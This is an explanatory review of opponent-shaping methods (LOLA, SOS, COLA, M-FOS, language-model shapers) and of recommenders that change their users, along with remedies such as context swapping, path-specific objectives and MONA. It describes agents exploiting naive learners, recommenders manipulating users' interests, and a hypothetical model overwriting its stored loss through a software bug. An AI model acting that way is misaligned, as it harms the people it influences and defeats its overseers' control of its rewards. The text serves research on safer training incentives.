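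An error in the world model can also push a policy to use an influence that doesn't exist. Suppose readers ignore the newspaper, and 60% of banks suffer runs whatever it prints. The recorded forecasts come from human analysts, who gave higher forecasts to weaker banks. A world model trained on the forecasts but not the banks' accounts might then learn the earlier line, 0.36 + 0.4p, as if the forecasts caused the runs. Training through this model raises the forecast to 0.80 for every bank, where the model predicts a loss of 0.232. The actual loss is 0.280, compared with 0.240 for the honest forecast of 0.60.

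To prevent steering, a developer could leave the forecast out of the world model's inputs. Relying on a gap in the data is riskier, because ordinary improvements to training can close it. If readers do react and the newspaper varies its forecasts slightly, as SuperMimic varies its robot's actions, the refitted world model can learn the true slope of 0.4. The next round of policy training then moves the forecast towards 0.80, even though nobody has changed the loss or the policy's training code.

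## Agents that differentiate through each other's learning

A world model must learn from data how the environment responds to a policy. If the environment includes another learning program, the developer may already know how that program responds, because its training rule is a formula. An agent can use the formula to predict the other's next update and differentiate the prediction with respect to its own parameters. Training the agent with this gradient steers what the other learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the two agents' interests partly agree.

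### Why independent learners defect

The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

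In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same players meet repeatedly and can react to earlier moves. A strategy called tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Defecting against it gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so a player who values the future enough will cooperate.

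Foerster and colleagues give each agent five parameters, which set its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. An agent's return V is the sum of its payoffs, discounted by a factor of 0.96 per round. A naive learner follows the gradient of its own return and treats the other agent's parameters as fixed. This gradient accounts for how the other agent reacts within a game, since those reactions are part of that agent's current policy, but not for how learning will change that policy.

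Suppose both agents start by cooperating half the time, whatever happened before. Because neither reacts to the other's moves, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 without making the other more likely to cooperate, so both learn to defect. In 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners ended with an average payoff of −1.98 per round.

An agent could do better by giving its partner a reason to cooperate. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects. If the partner's moves don't depend on the past, each time the partner cooperates it loses 1 and gains 0.96 × 2 × (p − q) one round later. The partner therefore does better by cooperating once p − q exceeds about 0.52. But a naive learner facing an unresponsive partner gains nothing from raising p − q, because the benefit comes only after the partner has learned from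 the change.

### Differentiating the other agent's next step

LOLA, the method named in Foerster and colleagues' title, evaluates agent 1's return after agent 2 has taken one naive learning step of size η. With a single parameter per agent for simplicity, the predicted step is

Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

and for small steps, agent 1's return afterwards is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁ + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂

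Agent 1 differentiates the right-hand side with respect to θ₁. Both factors in the product depend on θ₁, so the derivative has three parts:

naive gradient: ∂V₁/∂θ₁

look-ahead correction: Δθ₂ × ∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂

shaping term: η × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂

The naive gradient and the look-ahead correction make up the direct term, because they treat agent 2's step as fixed. The shaping term is the response term, which multiplies the effect of θ₁ on agent 2's learning step by the effect of that step on agent 1's return. Foerster and colleagues dropped the look-ahead correction in 2017 to focus on shaping.

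In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 gains whenever agent 2 learns to cooperate more. Agent 2's gradient towards cooperation grows as agent 1 becomes more likely to reward cooperation (higher p) and less likely to reward defection (lower q). The shaping term therefore raises p and lowers q, which moves agent 1 towards tit-for-tat.

The size of η matters because it multiplies the shaping term. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) found in *COLA* that all the methods they compared learned to defect when the look-ahead rate (the assumed size of the other agent's step) was 0.03.

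### What LOLA agents did

In Foerster and colleagues' 50 runs, pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients earned −1.06 per round, close to the −1 they would earn by always cooperating. The measure of tit-for-tat play was 81.0% for these pairs and 20.8% for naive pairs. The 20.8% can't be the share of naive pairs that cooperated, because the average return for naive pairs would then have been about −1.8.

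A form of the score-function estimator can estimate the shaping term from sampled games, so the agents don't need exact gradients. LOLA agents trained this way scored 66.4% on the same measure and earned −1.17.

Foerster and colleagues also paired different kinds of learner in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Pairing | Return of the first agent | Return of the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
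| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

A naive learner does better by switching to LOLA, whether its partner is naive or uses LOLA. When a LOLA agent is paired with a naive learner, the LOLA agent does better of the two, but the naive learner also does better than it would with another naive learner. Second-order LOLA assumes that the other agent uses LOLA and differentiates through the LOLA update. Against a LOLA agent, it earned less than ordinary LOLA did. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that two LOLA agents might form a stable pair, but they tested only gradient-based rules and warned that a broader search might find a way to exploit LOLA.

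"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also tests LOLA with neural-network policies in the Coin Game, where two agents move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Over ten training runs, naive learners collected coins indiscriminately, while LOLA agents collected their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when the agents had to infer each other's parameters from observed moves.

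### The tandem game

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, constructed a game in which LOLA makes both agents worse off. Two cyclists sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. The bicycle moves smoothly if x and y cancel, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses are

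L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

Each rider's naive gradient is 2(x + y) − 2, so naive learners settle wherever x + y = 1. Their losses then add up to 0. Together they could lower the total to −0.5 by moving to x + y = 0.5, but neither can gain by changing only their own force.

Suppose both riders now use the 2017 version of LOLA with a look-ahead rate of 0.1. At x + y = 1, rider 1 predicts that pushing one unit harder will make rider 2's next step 0.2 lower. Rider 1's loss falls at a rate of 2 per unit decrease in y, so the shaping term is 2 × −0.2 = −0.4, and rider 1 pushes harder. Rider 2 does the same. They settle at x + y = 1.25, where the naive gradient of +0.5 cancels a shaping term of −0.5. The total loss is now 0.625.

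Letcher and colleagues restored the look-ahead correction, which makes this outcome slightly worse. With all three parts of the gradient, the riders settle where

x + y = (1 − 2α) / (1 − 4α)

with α as the look-ahead rate. At α = 0.1, this gives 4/3 and a total loss of 8/9. Over 300 training runs, they measured an average loss of 4/9 per rider, as the formula predicts. They call the agents' behaviour "arrogant", because each pushes on the assumption that the other will give way.

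If rider 2 really is a naive learner, the assumption is correct. With the 2017 rule and a learning rate of 0.1 for both riders, x + y settles at about 1.11, but x keeps rising by about 0.022 per update while y falls by the same amount. Rider 1's loss falls without limit and rider 2's rises without limit, even though each of rider 2's updates would reduce its loss if x stayed fixed.

### Keeping the shaping and losing the arrogance

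The simplest fix is a stop-gradient on the predicted step, Δθ₂. This removes the shaping term, the one that makes both riders push too hard, and leaves the other two parts. The result is an older method called LookAhead. In the tandem game, LookAhead agents settle at x + y = 1, like naive learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, Letcher and colleagues found that LookAhead agents mostly defected, since they lack the shaping term that led agents to tit-for-tat.

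Stable opponent shaping (SOS) multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1, which it recalculates before every update. It lowers p if the shaping term would otherwise turn the update against LookAhead's direction, and shrinks p towards zero as the naive gradients vanish. In the tandem game, shaping therefore fades as x + y approaches 1, and SOS's average loss over 300 runs was 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, SOS agents played tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA agents did.

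Mutual defection is also a point where the naive gradients vanish, so a rule that fades there could leave the agents stuck. Letcher and colleagues deliberately made p start fading only very close to such points in the prisoner's dilemma. They prove that SOS converges to nearby stable points when its steps are small enough, but not that those points are good.

Another possible cause of the arrogance is that each LOLA agent wrongly assumes the other is naive. Willi and colleagues tested this idea with Consistent LOLA (COLA). It trains neural networks to output the two agents' updates, f₁ and f₂, so that each is the right shaping response to the other:

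f₁ = −α × ∂/∂x L₁(x, y + f₂)

and likewise for f₂. They prove that even such consistent rules can fail to settle at x + y = 1. For α = 0.1, solving the equations with straight-line rules gives one solution that settles at about 1.17, with a total loss of 0.40. Each rider now predicts the other correctly, but the correct prediction is that the other will ease off when pushed, so both still push too hard.

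| Rule used by both riders, look-ahead rate 0.1 | x + y | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 1 | 0 |
| LookAhead | 1 | 0 |
| SOS | 1 | 0 |
| One consistent solution | 1.17 | 0.40 |
| LOLA, 2017 version | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| LOLA with the look-ahead correction | 1.33 | 0.889 |

Consistency did help at high look-ahead rates, where LOLA often failed to converge. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes to split $10 either evenly or 8 to 2, and the other can reject the uneven split and leave both with nothing. Only COLA reliably found the even split at a high look-ahead rate, while every method found the uneven one at low rates.

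LOLA has a different weakness when the agents are neural networks. It may change the behaviour of two networks differently even if they start out behaving identically, because when their weights differ, the same small change in weights has a different effect on each. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) replaced the usual gradient step with one that penalizes changes in behaviour instead of changes in weights. Their method, POLA, also uses this kind of step to predict the other agent's update.

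The ideal form of POLA gives identical updates to agents that behave identically. The practical version approximates this and needs many more simulated games per update. In a prisoner's dilemma where networks could remember the whole game, POLA agents almost always cooperated across ten runs, while LOLA agents often learned to defect. POLA agents also defected against a program that never cooperated, so they had learned to reciprocate. The results in this game hardly changed when each agent inferred the other's policy from its moves.

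### Shaping without the derivative

LOLA and similar methods mostly look one learning step ahead and need a formula for that step. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) introduced M-FOS, which treats a whole learning history as one long game. Before each ordinary game, a "meta-agent" observes both players' current policies, or a record of recent play, and chooses the policy it will use next. It receives its payoff from that game as its reward, the other player learns from the game, and the cycle repeats. PPO or evolutionary search trains the meta-agent to maximize its reward over the whole history.

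The meta-agent can discover by trial that giving up reward early changes what the other player learns and leads to more reward later, even though no derivative passes through the other player's learning. The developer doesn't need to know the other player's learning rule, but the meta-agent has to play through many learning histories.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how a trained M-FOS agent treats a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma. The agent first gets the learner to cooperate consistently, then alternates between outright defection and an extortion strategy that takes most of the benefit while keeping cooperation worthwhile for the learner. When two M-FOS agents train against each other, they end up playing something close to tit-for-tat. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise summarizes M-FOS as exploiting naive learners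 and reciprocating with other shapers. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplified M-FOS for larger games.

LOQA (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness) drops the learning step in another way. It assumes that the other agent more often chooses actions with higher Q-values (the returns it expects from them), which resembles the softmax rule of Hudson's principal. An agent can then influence the other by changing which actions bring the other high returns, without predicting a change in the other's parameters.

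Advantage Alignment reduces this idea to a change in the reward signal. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it turned out than the agent's average. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which for two agents is

A₁\* = A₁(now) + βγ × (discounted sum of A₁ over past steps) × A₂(now)

where β sets the strength of shaping and γ is the discount factor. If things have gone well for agent 1 so far, the sum is positive and training favours actions that benefit agent 2. If they have gone badly, training favours actions that hurt it.

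One example is the prisoner's dilemma with β and γ close to 1, an opponent who cooperates half the time, and payoffs from the current round only. Cooperating has an average advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and +1 for agent 2, while defecting has +0.5 and −1. If the past sum is 2, the modified advantage is 1.5 for cooperating and −1.5 for defecting. If the past sum is −2, these become −2.5 and 2.5. Training with the modified advantage therefore rewards reciprocity directly. Developers can use it in PPO without changes, including for games with more than two agents and continuous actions.

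### Language models that shape each other

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted M-FOS to language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters. Each read a description of a two-player game and gave its move as a single token.

The naive learner saw the last round's moves and updated its parameters with PPO after every 20 rounds, to raise its reward over those rounds. The other copy, the shaper, also saw a running count of all results so far. It updated only after 100 rounds, by which time the naive learner had updated five times. The shaper's reward covered all 100 rounds, so its training gave credit for moves that changed the learner's later play.

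After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average payoffs per round, over five training runs for pairs with a shaper and five or ten for pairs without one.

| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
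| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperative version | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other agent gets 0. The learner's payoff of 0.10 therefore means that the shaper defected almost all the time, while the learner had learned to cooperate almost all the time. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. The learner could have raised its payoff to about 1 by defecting. One possible reason it didn't is that an agent that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so PPO has few examples from which to learn that defecting gives a higher payoff.

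In the stag hunt, two players who hunt the stag together each get the highest payoff, 4, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Nine in ten naive pairs ended up hunting hares. The shaper got its partner to hunt the stag with it in every run, and both benefited. In the cooperative prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The shaper then taught the learner to cooperate and cooperated in return.

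They also gave a naive learner the running counts for the current 20 rounds, and the two players still defected. The counts alone therefore don't explain the shaper's success. But the counts reset after every 20 rounds, so this test doesn't separate the effect of a longer memory from the effect of a reward that spans the other player's updates.

The experiments show that shaping can work in language models, but the researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game and for several kinds of opponent, while the naive learner's settings stayed nearly the same. They tested only one small model, which could not negotiate or explain its moves.

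One training problem resembles the distortions in earlier cases. PPO also trains the model to predict its own future reward, and with the default settings some agents began to output illegal tokens. Garcia Segura and colleagues say the agents did this to make their rewards easier to predict, and they reduced the weight of the prediction loss. Their explanation is doubtful, because PPO's prediction loss treats the recorded rewards as fixed labels, so its gradient gives no credit for making rewards more predictable. The prediction loss was initially far larger than the policy loss, and both changed the same weights, so the large updates may have damaged the policy.

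Two more papers extend this work. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) is about finding shaping rules rather than deriving them by hand, as LOLA's developers did. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) is about cooperation between agents that infer what the other player is like during play. Language models can adapt to a conversation without any change in their parameters, so a shaper might influence what they learn even if nobody retrains them.

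### Cooperation and exploitation

Foerster and colleagues present LOLA as a way for self-interested learners to reach cooperation, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes LOLA and M-FOS as spontaneously rediscovering strategies from game theory. The results support these descriptions when both agents can shape each other's learning. Neither agent's reward includes the other's welfare, but each makes cooperation more rewarding for the other. Independent learners, which ignore their influence on each other's learning, end up with the worst joint result in the prisoner's dilemma.

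The same objective leads to exploitation when only one agent shapes the other's learning. How badly the other agent does depends partly on how far ahead the shaper looks during training. LOLA looks one step ahead, and its naive partner still earned more than it would have with another naive learner. The language-model shaper trained over several of its partner's updates, and the partner earned a tenth of what two naive learners got. The games, models and training rules differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the longer horizon, but M-FOS also suggests that looking further ahead leaves the partner worse off.

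The effect of shaping also depends on the game. In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, so shaping can only shift reward between them. In the stag hunt, the best result for the shaper is also the best for its partner. Developers can't rely on shaping for cooperation when the partner is naive and exploiting it earns the shaper more reward. Garcia Segura and colleagues got cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by changing the shaper's reward.

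Knowledge of the other agent limits who can do this, and later methods need less of it.

| Method | What the shaper needs to know or assume about the other agent |
|---|---|
| LOLA and SOS | Its parameters or an estimate of them, its rewards, and that it takes naive gradient steps of a known size |
| COLA | Its parameters and rewards, and that it uses the matching consistent rule |
| POLA | Its behaviour and rewards, and that it learns by limited changes in behaviour |
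| LOQA and Advantage Alignment | Its rewards, or estimates of how much each action benefits it |
| M-FOS | Its policy or past play, over many rounds of its learning |
| The language-model shaper | Past moves, over many rounds of its learning |

A company that keeps its model's parameters and training code secret could still be vulnerable to the last two methods if the model learns from its interactions with outsiders. Stopping that learning would remove the shaper's influence on it, though a fixed policy can still be bad. A shaper can't change the strategy of a fixed tit-for-tat player, and a partner who values future payoffs enough does best by cooperating with that player.

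## Recommenders that can change their users

A news site can train a recommender to predict which article each reader will click. Its accuracy improves if it learns what readers like, but also if readers come to like whatever the site keeps showing them, or if readers with unusual tastes stop visiting. The ordinary gradient omits these effects on readers because no derivative passes through them. The incentive to change readers remains, however, and other parts of the training process, such as a rule for keeping the models that score best, can lead a recommender to act on it.

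### Why a gradient doesn't reward easier questions

*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) argues that supervised training tends not to reinforce this incentive. Suppose a network's answer to one question can affect the next question. A certain answer adds 0.1 to the loss on the first question but makes the second so easy that its loss falls by 0.5, so the total loss falls by 0.4. The gradient from the first question depends only on that question's loss, so it pushes the network away from that answer. The gradient from the second question strengthens the weights that answered the easy question correctly, which may not be the weights that made it easy.

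Manipulation could survive by luck if the same weights both made a later question easier and answered it. Demski considers this fragile because other weights, which he compares to parasites, may answer the easy question equally well without having caused the extra loss on the first question. They share the benefit, so the manipulative weights may be reinforced too little to offset that loss and may fade away. Reinforcement learning differs because it credits earlier actions with later rewards.

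Demski makes a similar argument about Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that weights hypotheses by how well they have predicted so far. A leading hypothesis might make later data simpler by giving worse predictions now. Every hypothesis is then scored on the simpler data, so one that predicts them well and didn't make the earlier, worse predictions gains weight until the first hypothesis no longer controls the output. Demski describes these ideas as rough intuitions and asks whether anyone can formalize them.

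In the comments, Wei Dai objected that a model with no reason to influence later questions could still tamper with the current one. Training might produce a mesa-optimizer, a model that pursues a goal of its own. If that goal were a low number in the memory location that stores the loss, the model would answer well throughout training, since good answers keep the number low. Once capable enough, it might output a string that exploits a software bug and overwrites the number. Another commenter expected training to produce simpler goals. Demski accepted that ignoring later questions isn't enough to guarantee that a model fits its answers to the world rather than changing the world to fit its answers. The objection is about what goals a trained model might have, so it doesn't affect the argument about gradients.

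### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether training methods lead models to act on such incentives. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own outputs. The change can be good. A collision warning, for example, is meant to make the driver brake and so prevent the crash it predicts.

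Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, every classifier would score better by memorizing the test set, and developers hide this incentive by withholding the test set during training.

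If a recommender doesn't change its users, the incentive to change them may be hidden from it, or it may have failed to learn how. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive that training reveals to it.

### A false prediction that makes later data quieter

In the supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The loss is the squared error, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero on the next step.

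Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero has an expected loss of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. One that always predicts 0.6 for the second number has an expected loss of 0 + 1 + 0.36 = 1.36. The false prediction has the lower loss, but the gradient doesn't account for the less variable data that follow it. At 0.6 the gradient averages 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which pulls the prediction back towards zero.

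Ordinary gradient descent passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), a method that trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, PBT replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to predict 0.6 tends to score well, so PBT copies its parameters. Learners in large populations often failed the test, although the loss and each learner's gradient were the same as before.

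### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is the agent's own previous move. The agent can't observe that move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains an agent 0.5 in the current round and loses it 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained agents with REINFORCE and a discount factor of zero, which gives no credit for later rewards, so the agents should defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because it shows that a supposedly short-sighted agent has learned to give up immediate reward for later reward.

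The agents defected when trained with REINFORCE alone. With population-based training (PBT) they often cooperated, especially when the population was large and the intervals between PBT steps were short. Large populations are more likely to include a learner that cooperates a lot by chance, and short intervals give PBT more opportunities to copy it.

One cause is that PBT can select on the later effects of earlier moves. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE process that adjusted the parameters to raise total reward over T rounds. The second process produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1.

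PBT produced cooperation even at T = 1, when it compares rewards from a single round. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between a learner's successive actions. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, which raises its current reward. In their example, five learners all cooperate and earn 0 until one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 in that round, and PBT copies it over another learner. But both defectors soon start earning −0.5 because of their own earlier defections, and PBT replaces them with cooperators within four more rounds.

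A similar correlation can mislead Q-learning even without a population. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero and had the agent pick a random move 10% of the time. In three of the five runs they show first, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Q-learning tracks the average reward for each move. When the agent mostly defects, most defections follow other defections and earn −0.5, which lowers the average for defecting. When it mostly cooperates, cooperating mostly earns 0. The two averages can end up almost equal, and cooperation persists.

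This failure occurred in only 10 of 30 runs overall, and only after Krueger and colleagues had given the agent an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and started it in the cooperative state. Without this set-up, Q-learning always learned to defect. Still, a discount factor of zero is less reliable than it appeared in the newspaper example. There it removed the agent's reason to print alarming articles, but that agent could tell on Friday which article it had printed on Monday. An agent that can't tell which effects came from its past moves may attribute them to its current move.

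### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. Each of N learners starts in its own copy of the environment, and they rotate through the copies, so a learner that improves an environment soon leaves it to another learner.

Suppose a cooperator and a defector play the game above. If each stays in its own copy, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector −0.5, so selection favours the cooperator. If they trade places every round, the cooperator always arrives after a defection and earns −1, while the defector always arrives after cooperation and earns 0.5. Selection now favours the defector, which benefits from cooperation without cooperating itself, like the parasites in Demski's argument.

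This also helps with a question from the comments on *Partial Agency*. One commenter suggested that evolutionary algorithms would tend to produce models that accept a loss now to reduce later losses. Demski doubted that the effect would last, and the commenter later withdrew the argument. The unit tests show that selection can favour such models when each has its own environment and keeps the benefits of changing it. But Demski's hypotheses all predict the same data, so they share the benefits of any change to it.

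In both unit tests, context swapping brought the undesired behaviour close to the level without PBT. The exception was a population of 10 learners with T = 1, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on mostly cooperative play in every run.

### A simulated news site

The third environment of Krueger and colleagues is a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step:

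1. The simulator picks a user, choosing types with higher loyalty to the site more often.
2. A small neural network predicts which article the user will click, and the site puts an article drawn from those predictions at the top.
3. The user clicks an article according to their interests, and the network trains on the click by ordinary gradient descent.
4. The user type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article.
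5. The user type becomes slightly more interested in that kind of article, at the expense of the others.

Krueger and colleagues based the last two steps on research into why people seek out agreeable content and why repetition makes claims more believable. They describe the resulting simulation as an extremely crude picture of reality. Even ordinary training changes the simulated users, so they tested whether selection makes the changes larger.

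They ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders, once with PBT and once without. PBT copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. With PBT, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. A single user type usually dominated the site within a few hundred steps.

More accurate recommenders might change users more even if training doesn't select for this, because they show people their favourite topic again and again. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. PBT changed users less than ordinary training did below 60% accuracy, and more above it. They suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can take advantage of the incentive to change users. The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of the incentive, because changing users is one way to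 become accurate.

Context swapping failed here. It mostly slowed learning in runs without PBT and had no clear effect on the changes in users in runs with it. The copies of the site start with the same users but diverge, so a recommender that suits one copy may be wrong for the next, whereas in the unit tests the best behaviour was the same in every copy.

Real companies also select among recommenders. According to *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025), the standard way to evaluate a change is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares engagement and business results. If users stay with one version long enough for their tastes to shift, the company may choose the version that made its users easier to please, much as PBT did. The simulation can't be used to estimate how large this effect is on real platforms, because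 its designers chose how quickly users change.

### Removing one path of influence

A stop-gradient would not help with PBT, because PBT uses the score itself, not its derivative. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) change the score. They first identify the part of the world's state that an agent should not use as a means to its goal, such as users' political beliefs. They call this state "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

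Write a for the agent's action, Z(a) for the delicate state that follows and R for the reward. The two objectives are

ordinary objective: R(a, Z(a))

path-specific objective: R(a, Z(ā))

where ā is a default action. The path-specific objective gives the agent credit for everything its action does except what it does through Z. In the calculation, Z takes the value it would have had under the default action. The agent's choice can't affect that value, so changing the real Z can't raise the score. This also blocks selection and trial and error, as long as they use the new score.

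The designer can estimate Z(ā) by simulating what would happen under a trusted default policy, by applying a rule for how the delicate state usually evolves, or, most simply, by holding that state at its current value. According to *Human Control* (2023), another special case is a proposal for agents that people may need to switch off. The agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction but chooses its actions as if they couldn't affect whether the instruction comes.

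Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the path-specific objective with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way would give 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can also barge the person into a river, which gives no reward but clears the short way. An ordinary agent does this and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. The path-specific objective evaluates the same plan as if the person were still blocking the short way, so the short way gives nothing and the agent goes the long way.

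If the person ends up in the river for another reason, the agent takes the short way. To show this, Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes barged by accident. They also calculated the reward each agent would get if barging had a penalty of 11.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average reward with a penalty for barging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
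| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | Takes the short way if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for cases where nobody can say how heavily to penalize each change, such as a change in people's beliefs. A designer who could write down the right penalty wouldn't need the method here.

They also applied it to Krueger and colleagues' news site. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to build loyalty, reasoning that a site may try to earn loyalty through good service. Each recommender still trained on real clicks by ordinary gradient descent. The only change was to PBT's score, which now measured how well the recommender would have done if users' interests had followed one of the three estimates above.

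Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in interests compared with ordinary PBT, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. This is better evidence than the comparison at equal accuracy, because Farquhar and colleagues changed only what PBT rewarded. It indicates selection had been causing part of the drift, at least in this simulation. Context swapping again did poorly, slowing the drift at first but leading to more of it by the end, because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

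Interests still drifted under the path-specific objective, and somewhat even when the site recommended articles at random, because the simulated users are designed to become more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require, for safety, that the delicate state be "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under deliberate pressure in the right places but not when somebody fumbles with it. Proving that a real system is stable remains an open problem.

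### No reward for changing users or for preserving them

A path-specific objective differs from an instruction to keep users as they are. Suppose a site shows a user one article today and another tomorrow, and earns one point per click. A calm article has a 50% chance of a click today and doesn't change the user's interests, so the chance of a click tomorrow is also 50%. A provocative article has a 40% chance of a click today but raises tomorrow's chance to 80%.

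The ordinary objective gives the calm article 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and the provocative one 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so the site shows the provocative one. The path-specific objective, with the calm article as the default, holds tomorrow's chance at 50% for both. The provocative article then scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the site shows the calm one.

If the provocative article had a 60% chance of a click today, its path-specific score would be 1.1, and the site would show it, still changing the user's interests as a side effect. A penalty of more than 0.4 for changing those interests would prevent this. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that the definition of an incentive to influence people should also cover effects usually dismissed as accidental side effects of optimization.

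But a penalty for any change in the user's interests gives a recommender an incentive to work against changes it didn't cause, such as a new interest in politics prompted by an election. A recommender trained with a path-specific objective can serve the new interest and has no incentive to reverse it. Krueger and colleagues often prefer that a system have no incentive to influence people's preferences, rather than an incentive to preserve them, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

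### What the designer has to know

To use a path-specific objective, the designer must divide the world into variables and decide which affect which. An omission can leave the unwanted path open. For example, if the designer protects users' political views but forgets their mood, the recommender can still gain by making them angry. Deciding what counts as delicate is also an ethical choice. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues left loyalty unprotected, so selection could still favour recommenders that gained the loyalty of easily predicted users and lost that of the rest.

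The designer also has to measure the delicate state, at least in part, and estimate how it would have developed under the default, but beliefs and preferences are hard to observe directly. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the path-specific effect. In the example above, the designer needs to know how a user who saw the provocative article today would respond tomorrow with the interests they would have had after the calm one, and no real user is ever in that position. A simulator can calculate the answer, but only if its assumptions about people are right. User models fitted to data have the same problem.

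A poor estimate of users' interests doesn't restore the recommender's incentive to change them, provided the estimate doesn't depend on its recommendations. For example, assuming that interests stay at their starting values is crude, but no recommendation can change those values. With a poor estimate, however, the recommender optimizes for interests its users don't have.

### Cutting by time instead of by path

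A designer who can't list the delicate variables can limit how far into the future rewards count in training. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train each action only on its own reward, which can include an overseer's judgement of whether the action will be useful later. They prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent can still have an incentive to manipulate the overseer's current judgement.

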